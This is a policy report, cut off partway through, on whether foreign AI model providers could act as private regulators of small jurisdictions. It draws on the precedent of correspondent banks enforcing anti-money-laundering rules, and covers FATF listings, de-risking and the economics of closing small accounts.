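# AI suppliers as regulators of small jurisdictions, and the precedent of correspondent banking

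## Small jurisdictions and the firms that supply their AI

Hospitals, banks and ministries in small countries buy most of their artificial intelligence from a few foreign firms. Their governments often have no AI law and few officials who could apply one. The foreign firms could address this gap by setting safety requirements as a condition of service and cutting off customers who ignore them. Large banks took on a similar role when they passed anti-money-laundering rules on to the small foreign banks whose payments they handled. These rules required banks to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity.

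In this report, a small jurisdiction is a state or self-governing territory with a small population and a small market. Examples include Tuvalu, Belize, Bermuda and Jersey, which otherwise have little in common. Bermuda and Jersey are rich financial centres with experienced regulators, while Tuvalu is a group of atolls with about ten thousand people.

### An invented case and two real ones

The following case is invented. The health ministry of an island state of 90,000 people has too few doctors, so nurses at its outlying clinics use a triage assistant, a program that helps them decide who needs a doctor first. A nurse types in the patient's symptoms, and the program sends the text to a general-purpose language model, which returns further questions to ask and then a grade of urgency. A company in California trained the model and charges the ministry for each use. The program and the patient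 records are on servers the ministry rents from a second foreign company. A local insurer covers the ministry against negligence claims but passes nearly all of the risk to a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) in Europe.

The ministry is the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI model in its own service or work. It depends on the services of three kinds of supplier. The Californian company is a model provider, which trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. The second company is a cloud platform. The third supplier is an insurer, backed by a reinsurer. Each attaches conditions to its service and can withdraw it. The model provider can revoke the ministry's access, the cloud platform can suspend its account, and the insurer can refuse to renew its policy or can exclude AI from it.

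If the assistant graded a man having a stroke as fit to wait until Monday, an inquiry would ask whether the nurse could have overruled the grade, whether the ministry had ever tested the assistant on local patients, and whether the model had changed the week before. The ministry can answer the first two questions, but only the model provider can answer the third. On an island this size, the ministry that would normally hold the inquiry would also be under suspicion.

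Rwanda, a much larger country, has run something close to this. It has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, according to IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), a collection of national experiences that Singapore's digital regulator compiled with the Rwandan government. Chatbots there led call-centre nurses through a series of questions to help them identify critical cases. The best-known such service in Rwanda, Babyl, belonged to the British company Babylon. According to Humuza's *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), it had a ten-year agreement with the government, reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities and had enrolled two million patients by August 2020.

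Then the parent company ran short of money. By August 2023 it had filed for bankruptcy for two American subsidiaries, and Rwanda's health minister was meeting Babyl's local head to draw up a contingency plan (*UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare*, The EastAfrican, 2023). The service stopped the following month. Humuza and co-workers attribute the closure to several implementation problems, including poor integration with clinics and shaky financing. However, they had finished their interviews by January 2023, so the interviews cannot show how much the parent's collapse mattered. Babylon was not enforcing any rule when the service ended, but the episode still illustrates the risk to a health system of relying on one foreign firm, since a ten-year agreement did not keep the service running.

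A newer Rwandan programme involves a model provider directly. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million plan to put AI tools into 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, pointed out that the announcements left open where the computing would take place, who would own a model adapted to Rwandan data, and who would pay after 2028.

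### Why public regulation is thin

Many real jurisdictions are in the same position as the island in the invented case. No member of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of fifteen states and territories, has a binding AI law, according to the *Final Report* (2026) of the Caribbean AI Task Force, a panel set up by the region's telecommunications ministers. The panel concluded that AI in the region is "largely subject to the standards and practices of foreign providers". On this account, foreign firms' standards already take the place of law, whether or not anyone intended it.

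General laws that might cover AI are patchy too. Eleven of the fifteen members have passed a data protection act, but passing an act and applying it have turned out to be different things, as the Caribbean AI Task Force found when it went through them one by one:

| Member | Law | State of the law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Bahamas | 2003 | In force, with a commissioner |
| Barbados | 2019 | In force since 2021, with a commissioner |
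| Jamaica | 2020 | In force since December 2023, with a working regulator |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2011 | Partly in force, with no functioning regulator |
| Grenada | 2023 | Passed, but the enforcement body is not yet at work |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines | 2003 | Never brought into force |
| Dominica, Haiti | None | No data protection statute |

When Devpolicy's *Bridging the divide* appeared in July 2025, no Pacific island country had published a national AI strategy, and most lacked comprehensive laws on data privacy, consumer protection or online conduct.

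Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state responsible for technology in the Maldives, estimates that many small-island data protection or digital regulators have between one and five specialist staff. He gives the figure in *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a presentation to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. He had reviewed fourteen national strategies and consulted practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea, so the figure is best read as an informed estimate, but it is plausible. A regulator with three staff has to handle complaints, registrations and advice to ministers before it can consider testing a neural network, and Shareef doubts that it could meaningfully audit one without help from neighbouring states.

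Small states also lack bargaining power. Shareef's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* describes a small state that wants to buy a national digital identity system. It may find two credible vendors, and the contract would be too small to matter much to either. Officials would like a system that gives every citizen access, creates no capacity for surveillance, lets the state audit every algorithm and costs less than half a million dollars, but they know before drafting the tender that nobody will bid on those terms. The Caribbean AI Task Force likewise judges that no single CARICOM member has a market large enough to make a multinational provider accept a customised audit.

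Dependence makes this worse, because a government cannot credibly threaten to leave a supplier it cannot replace. Shareef's starkest example is a minister who must choose between having no early warning of cyclones and relying on a foreign firm's model that nobody on the island can inspect.

Small jurisdictions can gain some control over AI through procurement. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report that drew on work with eleven countries and territories, found that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software update cycles rather than in policy documents. According to a UNDP follow-up on Trinidad and Tobago, officials and other participants there saw this as an advantage, because a ministry can write its expectations into a contract without waiting for parliament. This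 approach is sound when a ministry commissions a system from a local software company, but it helps much less when the supplier offers the same standard terms worldwide and the ministry can only accept or decline them.

### The case that deployer states can regulate

Some legal scholars think this picture is too gloomy. *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, a post for the Oxford law faculty by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, separates "developer states", where companies build the large models, from "deployer states", where businesses only use them. Almost every country is a deployer state. Building a frontier model takes enormous resources, so only a few firms in a few countries do it, but many firms in many places can adapt and use one because that is closer to ordinary software work.

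Hacker and his co-authors argue that this dispersion of deployers helps the regulator. A deployer has premises, staff and a bank account inside the country, so a court can fine it without asking a foreign government for help. No single deployer is big enough to capture the regulator or hire all its experts. Deployers who obey the rules have reason to want their rivals held to them. Deployers also want safer models and someone to share liability with, which makes them allies of the state against the model providers. Hacker and his co-authors expect small jurisdictions to do better here than they did with social media platforms, where a state faced a few giants with little or no local presence.

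Practice supports them in places. In August 2026 the Bermuda Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks and insurers, proposed guidance on AI for the firms it already regulates. The law firm Walkers' *BMA consults on AI guidance for Bermuda financial services sector* (2026) explains that the proposal involves no new statute, licence or approval procedure, and that it ties the expected controls to the risk of each AI application, regardless of the firm's size. Two years earlier, IMDA had suggested that small states take this approach, starting from existing law on matters such as personal data or misinformation, checking whether it covers the harm, and adding guidelines where it does not.

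Even Vatican City has AI guidelines, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Its government has since named a five-member commission to draft further regulations, according to Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The commission also gives opinions on AI systems that the state's authorities propose to test or use. Its members come from the legal, telecommunications and security offices.

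A very small jurisdiction can write rules, but Hacker and colleagues say the market of deployers must be diverse and competitive for such rules to work. An island of 90,000 people may have one hospital, two or three banks and a government that buys nearly everything else. It would have no rival triage services to complain about the ministry's, and the same treasury would pay both the regulator and the deployer. Bermuda was better placed because its financial regulator had supervised a large international insurance market since long before AI. Few island health ministries have anything comparable to build on.

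The argument also does not extend to the model itself. Hacker et al. concede that deployer states will still find it hard to regulate providers of general-purpose models, and they recommend coalitions that work through international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. Shareef's proposals for small islands have the same limit. He sets out five requirements for AI in public services and grades them by how soon a small state could impose them. Logs of automated decisions, and a human reviewer who can overturn them, are feasible in the near term because the deployer can supply both. Thirty days' notice before a model changes, and storage of citizens' data inside the country, depend on the supplier, so they will have to wait until small states have more market power and better regional cloud services. In the triage case, an energetic local regulator could make the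 ministry keep logs and let nurses overrule the machine, but it could not find out what the provider did to the model in the week before the stroke.

### Private enforcement of public rules

A state that cannot directly influence the conduct it wants to change can sometimes rely on a firm that can. Private enforcement of public rules here means that a firm checks whether the parties it deals with follow a public rule and penalises those that do not, most often by refusing to deal with them. The classic term for such a firm is "gatekeeper", which the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman defined in 1986 as a third party able to "prevent misconduct by withholding support". (Hacker and his co-authors use "private enforcement" to mean lawsuits brought by private parties.)

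Auditors are the textbook gatekeepers, because a company needs an accountant's signature before it can publish its annual report. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a newer and stronger form, in which American agencies enlist large companies at the centre of an industry to police their business partners. The Federal Trade Commission expected Facebook to monitor how app developers handled personal data. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP had to audit the operators of its offshore platforms. American Express had to monitor the debt collectors and call centres it used. The large firm typically writes the rule into its contracts and reserves a right to inspect. If it finds a breach, it presses the partner to fix it or ends the relationship.

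Van Loo also explains why the second form has more force. An auditor's client can take its business elsewhere, which makes the auditor timid. In the second form, the enforcing company is usually the customer, and its threat to stop buying can be devastating. A debt collector, for example, cannot easily do without American Express.

An AI supplier sells to the party it would be policing, as an auditor does, but a health ministry serving 90,000 citizens is too small a customer for the supplier to fear losing. The supplier can therefore be strict. It also has little to gain from being careful, because sending someone to find out how local nurses use the assistant could easily cost more than the account brings in.

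In Van Loo's cases, a public agency could punish the large firm for ignoring violations. He still worried about accountability, because rules made this way skip the public consultation that normal regulation requires and seldom come before a judge. The island's patients would be in a worse position, because the rule might come from a foreign legislature they do not elect, or from the supplier's own terms of use, with no public rule behind them.

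Pressure from suppliers could improve deployers' conduct or cut off their access to AI, and discussions of the subject tend not to distinguish the two. In the first case, a model provider insists that a nurse must be able to overrule the assistant and that the ministry must keep a log, and the ministry complies to keep the service. In the second, the provider decides that checking a tiny customer in a country with no AI regulator costs too much, and closes the account. Both outcomes remove a risk for the provider, but they are nearly opposite for patients, since in the second the clinic goes back to a queue and a tired nurse, or the ministry turns to a cheaper model that comes with no conditions. The same policy can improve conduct among the customers a supplier keeps and cut off the rest.

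Evidence from AI on how often each would happen is recent and limited, because suppliers have only begun to set such conditions and nobody has tracked their effects in small jurisdictions. Banking is the best-measured precedent. Central banks and international bodies have counted the cross-border accounts that large banks closed, and reviewers have graded many countries on whether their anti-money-laundering controls work. Researchers can therefore examine the gains and losses in banking separately.

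## How correspondent banks came to enforce anti-money-laundering rules abroad

Few banks have branches in every country where their customers want to send money, so banks hold accounts with one another. A correspondent bank, usually in a large economy, holds accounts for foreign banks, called respondent banks, and makes payments for them. This was an ordinary commercial service until governments, especially after 2001, began to hold correspondents responsible for the money that passed through these accounts.

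### One payment to Tonga

Money from relatives abroad is equivalent to just over 30 per cent of Tonga's gross domestic product, according to *Developments in Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2018), an article in the Reserve Bank of Australia's bulletin. Suppose a Tongan fruit picker in Queensland wants to send her mother A$390, which is about the average transfer from Australia to the Pacific islands.

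She could ask her own bank to send it. The bank takes A$390 and a fee from her account, and adds A$390 to an account that a Tongan bank keeps with it in Australia. It sends the Tongan bank a message naming the mother, and the Tongan bank adds the same value in pa'anga, the local currency, to the mother's account. No cash crosses the Pacific. The Tongan bank now has more Australian dollars, which it can sell to a shopkeeper in Tonga who has to pay an Australian supplier.

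Most people use a cheaper route. Money transfer operators, which range from Western Union to businesses with one employee, handle about 80 per cent of remittances to the Pacific by number and charge roughly 40 per cent less than banks. If the picker pays her A$390 to a family firm in Brisbane, the firm deposits the cash in its account at an Australian bank. By the end of the week forty people have each paid the same sum, so the firm orders a single transfer of A$15,600. The Australian bank takes that amount from the firm's account and adds it to the Tongan bank's account. The Tongan bank credits the firm's business partner in Nuku'alofa, the capital. He withdraws the money and pays the forty families on a list that the Brisbane firm sent him directly.

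Both banks have seen only a payment between two small businesses, not the picker or her mother. The picker is a customer of the Australian bank's customer. The bank can trust the firm to know her or ask for the list, which takes staff time on a payment that earns the bank very little.

If the transfer had been in US dollars, it would probably have settled through accounts at an American bank. American law reaches banks in places like Tonga mainly through such accounts.

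### FATF's standards and reviews

The anti-money-laundering rules begin with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. FATF published its first recommendations in 1990 and extended them to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It cannot pass a law or fine a bank. Governments turn its recommendations into national law, and FATF sends officials from other countries to check whether they have done so. Regional bodies modelled on FATF review most small jurisdictions, and the one for Asia and the Pacific reviews Tonga.

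For two decades the reviewers mainly checked whether a country had the required laws, which FATF calls technical compliance. *Blame Game*, Nance and Tsingou's study of the politics of correspondent banking, recounts that FATF's members decided in 2012 to grade effectiveness as well, meaning whether the laws work in practice.

FATF can put a country with serious failings on one of two public lists. The grey list names countries under increased monitoring, whose governments have promised to carry out an action plan by agreed dates. The black list names countries against which FATF asks its members to act, and in October 2026 it contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Listing is slow. According to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025), Lebanon's review was completed in May 2023, and the country made its commitment in October 2024. For Bolivia, the gap was eighteen months.

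The country under review bears the burden of this stage, mostly in officials' time. A small state is assessed against the same forty recommendations as Germany, often with only a handful of lawyers to do the work. It could ignore a bad result if listing brought only embarrassment, but foreign lawmakers and banks act on the list.

### Section 312 and the correspondent's duty

The United States Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001. Section 312 requires any American bank that holds an account for a foreign bank to run a programme capable of detecting and reporting money laundering through that account. Bank examiners work from a common manual, and the relevant part, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, lists what the American bank must weigh:

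- the respondent's business and the markets it serves
- the purpose of the account and the activity to expect in it
- how long the relationship has lasted, and of what kind it is
- the respondent's own anti-money-laundering record
- the anti-money-laundering and supervisory regime of the country that licensed the respondent

Because of the item on the licensing country, each bank's file covers the quality of that country's laws and regulators. A careful bank in Nuku'alofa can train its staff and buy better software, but only the Tongan authorities can improve its standing on this item.

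American banks must run enhanced checks on some respondents. These include banks with an offshore licence, which bars the holder from dealing with citizens of the place that issued it or in its currency. They also include banks from countries that an international body has designated as non-cooperative, if the United States belongs to that body and agreed with the designation. The American bank has to watch these respondents' transactions more closely and find out whether other foreign banks use the account through them, an arrangement known as nesting. If a respondent's shares are not publicly traded, the American bank must also identify everyone who owns 10 per cent or more of it.

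An American bank must have procedures for cases where it cannot complete its checks. These must set out when the bank will refuse the account, suspend it, report it to the authorities or close it. The rule does not require the bank to help a weak respondent improve.

The correspondent initially pays for this work. The weakness of the law is that it relies on the bank's judgement. Checks must be "risk-based" and "reasonably designed", but the manual doesn't specify how much checking is certain to be enough. A bank may learn that it did too little only when an examiner or a prosecutor disagrees with its judgement.

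### Fines and the BNP Paribas case

On 30 June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $8.9 billion. The charges concerned economic sanctions, not money laundering. For years the bank had moved dollars through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and its staff had left those clients' names out of payment messages. It routed some of the Sudanese payments through other banks in the region, so they reached New York from banks with no obvious tie to Sudan. New York State's financial regulator also barred parts of BNP Paribas from clearing dollars in New York for a year.

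BNP Paribas's staff knew whom they were paying, and most correspondent banks had done nothing comparable. Yet banks took the case as a warning about their clients' clients. The forbidden parties were further back in the chain of accounts than the New York office's direct customers, much as the picker is behind the firm in Brisbane. American sanctions law can also penalise a bank that handled a forbidden payment without knowing who was behind it.

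This is in tension with section 312. According to the FFIEC manual, American regulations contain no general requirement to check a respondent's customers, and a correspondent decides for itself how much it needs to know about them. The manual adds that the bank may have to ask about the business behind a respondent's transactions to comply with sanctions. A correspondent could therefore follow the money-laundering rule exactly, leave its respondents' customers unexamined, and break sanctions law because of one of them. Banks complained that examiners in practice expected them to "Know Your Customer's Customers".

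Nance and Tsingou are sceptical of the complaint. They cite a 2016 calculation by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that breaches of anti-money-laundering rules accounted for only 16 per cent of all misconduct fines on banks. Fewer than a fifth of the 24 fines above $100 million were for such breaches. Banks received the famous penalties for long patterns of sanctions violations, and the IMF described the conduct in the American cases as "repeated, systematic, and egregious". At a conference in 2023, one of them heard a banking official complain of fines for putting a wrong address on a report of suspicious activity, a claim they treat as hyperbole. They acknowledge that money-laundering fines make up a larger share in data covering 2000 to 2021.

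The IMF figures are good evidence that an honest correspondent with ordinary lapses was unlikely to be punished as BNP Paribas was, but weaker evidence of what banks feared. A compliance officer deciding whether to keep a small account in 2014 had BNP's $8.9 billion penalty in mind, and perhaps even more its year without dollar clearing. BNP had hidden its clients, but after its penalty banks also became more cautious about respondents that had hidden nothing.

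### The questionnaire and the risk score

To carry out its legal duty, the correspondent questions the respondent. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, publishes a standard questionnaire that covers topics such as ownership, products, staff training, and how the respondent identifies its customers and screens them against sanctions lists. The correspondent may also write duties into a contract, including a duty to answer requests for information, although American rules do not require such a contract.

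The correspondent then compares the respondent's answers with the activity in the account. FFIEC does not expect banks to examine every transaction, but a periodic review has to establish whether the kind and volume of payments match what the respondent declared. If the Tongan bank had described an account for remittances and imports, and large payments began to arrive for companies in a country where it had no known business, the correspondent would suspect that another bank was using the account through the Tongan bank, a practice called nesting.

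The correspondent decides how often and how closely to review each account according to its assessment of the respondent's risk. Many banks express that assessment as a score, which depends partly on the respondent's home country, including whether that country is on the grey list.

FATF does not ask for enhanced checks on grey-listed countries. Its October 2025 statement repeated this and added that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers, but it also encouraged all jurisdictions to take the list into account in their risk analysis. National authorities pass this encouragement on. After FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the list in February 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions, published *Financial Action Task Force Identifies Jurisdictions with Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). It told American banks to consider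 FATF's position when reviewing their policies and reminded them of their section 312 duties, but warned them against using those duties as grounds for "wholesale or indiscriminate de-risking". De-risking means ending or restricting business with whole categories of clients to avoid risk instead of managing it. In New Zealand, where many Pacific migrants work, the Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) tells supervised firms that it is important to stay up to date with both FATF lists.

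Papua New Guinea's listing on 13 February 2026 made a bank there riskier on paper than a bank with identical controls in Solomon Islands, which was not on the list. Nothing about the Papua New Guinean bank had changed, but its correspondent now had a reason to ask more questions and review the account more often. If it did neither, it would have had to explain why to an examiner.

The United Kingdom went further than FATF. Until June 2026 its regulations treated any country on FATF's black or grey list as high-risk, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) set out in February. British firms had to apply enhanced checks to every customer established in such a country, including existing ones. They could vary the intensity of the checks but could not omit them. A bank in Monaco or the British Virgin Islands, both then on the grey list, faced these checks in London whatever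 its own record. The government has since narrowed the rule so that, from 30 June 2026, the automatic checks apply only to countries on the black list, according to IPA's *The Money Laundering & Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), a notice to insolvency practitioners.

How long a country stays on the FATF lists seems to matter more than being listed at all. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) compares countries by the share of their correspondents they lost between 2012 and 2018. Repeated designation by FATF as high-risk was associated with an extra loss of about 20 percentage points, while shorter spells on the list of monitored countries had a weak effect, if any. Rice and von Peter call their analysis preliminary. It is cross-sectional, so part of the difference may come from other features of the countries that stayed listed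 longest. The results still suggest that a government can limit the damage by acting quickly.

### The respondent's choice

The respondent has to satisfy its correspondent or risk losing the account. It pays for the staff and software needed to answer the correspondent's questions, and the cost per customer is higher in a bank with ten thousand customers than in one with ten million. It then makes similar demands of its own clients. In the Tongan case, the bank would ask the partner in Nuku'alofa for the list of forty families, and the Australian bank would ask the Brisbane firm for the same list. In this way, a rule that governments agreed through FATF reaches a family business that may never have heard of it.

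The arrangement depends on the respondent knowing what the correspondent wants, which is not always the case. An IMF study of the Caribbean found that correspondents sometimes withdrew after many years without giving respondents a chance to answer their concerns, and *Developments in Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* records similar events in that region. A bank that does not know why it lost its account cannot correct the problem, and neighbouring banks learn only that they could lose their accounts too.

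A respondent bank without a correspondent of its own can also escape some of the pressure by sending its payments through another foreign bank that still has one. This is legal and can keep a small country connected, but it puts the correspondent further from the people paying and receiving, so FFIEC treats it as a possible source of extra risk. Pushing a weak bank out of a direct account can therefore make its payments harder to monitor.

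### The state's choice to legislate

A government has a reason to pass the laws FATF wants if its banks are losing correspondent accounts or it expects to be listed. Samoa strengthened its anti-money-laundering framework while training money transfer operators' staff in their legal duties. Taxpayers bear the cost of such measures, sometimes with help from abroad. Australia's foreign ministry, for example, has paid for AUSTRAC, the Australian financial intelligence agency, to support its counterparts in the Pacific.

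Monaco shows how a rich small state can respond. It made its commitment to FATF in June 2024. By October 2025 it had expanded its financial intelligence unit, given prosecutors more resources, seized more property suspected to come from crime and asked more often for foreign help in tracing assets. FATF still wanted faster reports of suspicious transactions and penalties that would deter. It took Monaco off its grey list on 30 October 2026, 28 months after the commitment. *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (Brodie, 2026) presented the removal as a triumph.

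Money and a working state made that possible. Haiti, a much larger but far poorer country, made its commitment in June 2021. It has since made progress, but all its deadlines had expired by June 2025, and gang violence had weakened the state that was supposed to carry out the plan. Syria had completed its plan on paper by 2014, but it stayed on the list because the security situation prevented FATF from visiting to confirm the reforms. In countries like these, even strong pressure from banks and reviewers may produce little, because the government cannot do what they ask.

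A government might also decide that compliance is not worth the expense. The country's banks would then face the consequences, since they cannot change the law their correspondents have on file.

### FATF's statement of 2014

By the early 2010s, banks in poorer countries were complaining that their correspondents were ending relationships with them, and large banks were blaming anti-money-laundering rules. FATF responded in October 2014, four months after the BNP Paribas plea. It said that banks should decide case by case and end a relationship only where they could not mitigate the risk. It also said that anti-money-laundering rules were not the only cause of de-risking, and listed other causes, including low profits, capital requirements, reputational risk and anxiety after the financial crisis.

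A year later FATF (2015) put it more strongly, saying that its standards did not permit "the wholesale cutting loose of entire countries and classes of customer" without serious regard to their actual risk. It told supervisors that its approach was not one of "zero failure", so penalties should be proportionate to the lapse. FATF also acknowledged that de-risking could push payments into channels that nobody monitored.

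The Tongan corridor is a fair test of this advice. In 2017 AUSTRAC rated the risk of money laundering and terrorist financing through remittances from Australia to the Pacific as low, given the small sums, the customers involved and how little crime was linked to the operators. A bank that reviewed the Brisbane firm individually would probably have kept it as a customer. But individual reviews cost money, and FATF's reassurance did not bind the authorities that imposed the fines. The Reserve Bank of Australia's 2018 article still described correspondent banks as likely to expect zero tolerance from the authorities.

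Nance and Tsingou are less sympathetic to the banks. Large banks could not credibly threaten to leave the American or European market over the rules, so their leverage came from threatening to drop small foreign banks. In their account, that threat won the banks an alliance with the countries at risk of losing access, and governments that had tightened the rules for decades started to ask whether they had gone too far. FATF began work on the "unintended consequences" of its standards in 2021. If Nance and Tsingou are right, governments gave the correspondent banks bargaining power by making them enforcers.

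## Why banks closed accounts instead of supervising them

A correspondent bank with doubts about a respondent can either check it more closely and press it to improve, or close its account. FATF wanted banks to close accounts only where they could not manage the risk, but closing was usually cheaper when the respondent brought in little money.

### The exit condition

Consider one account over one year. Call the correspondent's revenue from it R, counting fees and any other business the respondent brings. The correspondent spends C on due diligence, meaning the work of checking the respondent and watching its payments. Each year there is also a chance, p, that the authorities will penalise the correspondent over something that went through the account, and the penalty would cost it L. Averaged over many years, penalties cost p × L a year. The correspondent can therefore expect to make R −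 C − pL, and it has a commercial reason to keep the account only if

R > C + pL

The exit condition is met when the revenue from an account no longer covers the cost of checking the customer plus the expected penalty for its misconduct. This formula makes the respondent's account look slightly more worth keeping than it is, because it leaves out other costs, such as the capital a bank must hold, and assumes that a bank fears one chance in a thousand of losing $50 million no more than a certain loss of $50,000.

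Correspondent banks earn less from smaller respondent banks. They tend to charge by volume, according to the *FSB Correspondent Banking Data Report* (2017) from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. They also often make no money on the payments themselves and offer the service to attract other business, according to *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* (D'Hulster, Morris and colleagues, 2023). A bank in Tonga has little other business to offer them.

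The cost of supervising a respondent bank, C, hardly shrinks with the bank's size. Even for the smallest respondent, the correspondent's staff have to go through the questionnaire and the home country's laws before the first payment, and repeat much of this at every review. Some of the cost varies with size, since more payments produce more alerts for staff to investigate, but a small bank that handles many remittances can produce many alerts while bringing in very little in fees.

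Few banks know how much it costs them to take on and serve a respondent. *Drivers & Impacts of Derisking* (Artingstall, Dove and colleagues, 2016), a study for Britain's financial regulator, gives estimates from one bank. The bank's specialist teams spent about £2,300 to £3,300 taking on a respondent and £1,400 to £2,000 a year serving it afterwards, depending on the respondent's risk. A report from an outside investigator cost a further £7,000 to £20,000.

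These sums look too small to explain many closures. But the British branch of a foreign bank dropped most of its 300 correspondent relationships after a detailed review of their profitability, even though they had brought in an average of about £30,000 a year each. Either that branch's full costs were many times £2,000, or it expected a much larger profit than the formula requires.

### A worked example

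Suppose, for illustration, that due diligence on an account costs $80,000 a year, the yearly chance of a penalty is 0.1 per cent, and a penalty would cost $50 million. The expected penalty is then $50,000 a year, so the account has to bring in more than $130,000 a year to be worth keeping.

| | Larger respondent | Small respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (R) | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Due diligence (C) | $80,000 | $80,000 |
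| Expected penalty (pL) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected result | +$70,000 | −$90,000 |
| Expected result if p falls to zero | +$120,000 | −$40,000 |

The correspondent keeps the larger respondent and drops the small one, although it considers them equally likely to cause a penalty. The small bank could retrain its staff and buy better software, and its government could pass every law FATF asks for. Even if these reforms reduced p, the probability of a penalty, to zero, the correspondent would still drop the bank, because the account brings in $40,000 and the checks cost $80,000.

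In this example, reform changes the outcome only for a respondent that brings in between $80,000 and $130,000. If a respondent brings in $100,000, reform turns the correspondent's expected loss of $30,000 into an expected profit of $20,000, so the respondent has a strong reason to improve. A respondent that brings in less than C gains nothing from reform, at least for this account. Pressure from a correspondent can therefore be strongest on mid-sized respondents and have almost no effect on the smallest.

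Closer supervision would not make the small respondent's account profitable either. If another $20,000 of checking halved the chance of a penalty, it would cut expected penalties by $25,000. The correspondent would therefore do it for the larger respondent, but for the small one it would only reduce the expected loss from $90,000 to $85,000.

Reform might also reduce C if the correspondent then moved the respondent to lighter checks. The bank that gave Artingstall and colleagues its estimates put the cost of standard due diligence at about £300 a client and enhanced due diligence at £1,600 to £2,400, but it applied enhanced due diligence to every respondent, whatever the respondent's record.

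Instead of closing the account, the correspondent could charge the small bank more. Some did, and respondents told the World Bank of steep price rises and of new minimum thresholds below which the correspondent would close the account. Banks in Britain were reluctant to charge more, according to Artingstall and colleagues. Some thought a surcharge would look almost like a bribe to keep undesirable business, or would reveal to customers how the bank had rated them. Others feared the regulator would consider it unfair. Artingstall and colleagues thought some of these banks too cautious, and noted that customers would often prefer a higher fee to losing the account. Small respondents could also pool their business so that one set of checks served several of them.

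### Guessing at the penalty

The example assumes that the correspondent knows p, but no compliance officer can tell a 0.1 per cent chance from a 0.3 per cent chance. The larger respondent stops being worth keeping once p passes 0.24 per cent, and at 0.3 per cent the correspondent expects to lose $30,000 a year on it. A slightly higher estimate of p is therefore enough to make the correspondent close a profitable account.

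The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), based on surveys of banks and their regulators, reports that banks could not price the risk because they did not know how supervisors' expectations would change or what a mistake would cost. One respondent wrote that banks were supposed to follow the risks but "what we have is a fear based approach".

Artingstall and colleagues likewise found that most banks did not estimate compliance costs when they worked out the profit on a customer, though managers had a general sense of them. Some banks closed profitable accounts because they believed no amount of checking could make the chance of a huge fine small enough, and they feared that the damage to their reputation would be worse than the fine. The exit condition is thus a simplified account of the pressures on a bank, and few banks calculated it.

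The Marshall Islands came close to being cut off in this way. The country uses the US dollar, and its only domestic commercial bank had access to the American payment system through First Hawaiian Bank, a subsidiary of BNP Paribas. In 2015, the year after its parent's $8.9 billion penalty, First Hawaiian warned that it might close the accounts by the end of 2016. Alwazir, Jamaludin and colleagues (2017) report in *Challenges in Correspondent Banking in the Small States of the Pacific* that it was concerned about the cost of complying with new American rules, especially after that penalty. First Hawaiian later agreed to keep the accounts open until the Marshallese bank found another correspondent or resolved its outstanding compliance problems. The Marshallese authorities began drafting a new anti-money-laundering law and met American regulators. Here the threat of closure did prompt some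 action, perhaps because First Hawaiian gave the bank time to respond.

### One risk for a whole country

So far, each respondent has had its own p, but correspondents often judge a country's banks together. The World Bank describes a small financial centre where the US Treasury's FinCEN named one bank as a primary money-laundering concern. That bank lost all its correspondents, and the other banks in the jurisdiction then lost many of theirs, although they had no dealings with it. One bad bank may be a sizeable part of the banking system in a small financial centre, whereas in a large country it is one among hundreds.

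Some correspondents left a country merely because others were leaving. Large banks told the World Bank that they worried about being "the last man standing." Leaving can be rational even if the country is no riskier than before, since the last correspondent takes on payments that the others refused, and an examiner may ask why it stayed.

Banks rarely say they practise wholesale exclusion, which means refusing all customers in a jurisdiction whatever their individual conduct. The banks Artingstall and colleagues interviewed insisted that they judged each customer separately. But they scored customers on the same few characteristics, such as country and type of business, and normally considered those above a set score too risky. A bank that applies such a system consistently will reject similar customers together, and those customers will find the result hard to distinguish from a ban.

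Respondent banks then make the same calculation about their own customers. For the Tongan bank that holds an account for the Brisbane firm's partner, the worst penalty is losing its Australian correspondent, and it could lose most of its foreign business as a result. Even a tiny chance of that outweighs the fees from one money transfer operator. Artingstall and colleagues saw letters from large banks to smaller ones listing types of client whose payments they did not want to process, but smaller banks often dropped such customers without a letter. In the Financial Stability Board's survey, 35 per cent of the reasons respondents gave for dropping them concerned perceived risk, 34 per cent concerned the extra checks, and only 22 per cent were requests or general concerns from a correspondent.

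### How a place with little crime can rate as high risk

A small jurisdiction can also start with a high p because of how assessors measure risk. FATF treats risk as a combination of threat (roughly the amount of crime that could produce money to launder), vulnerability (the weakness of the defences) and consequence (the harm if dirty money gets through).

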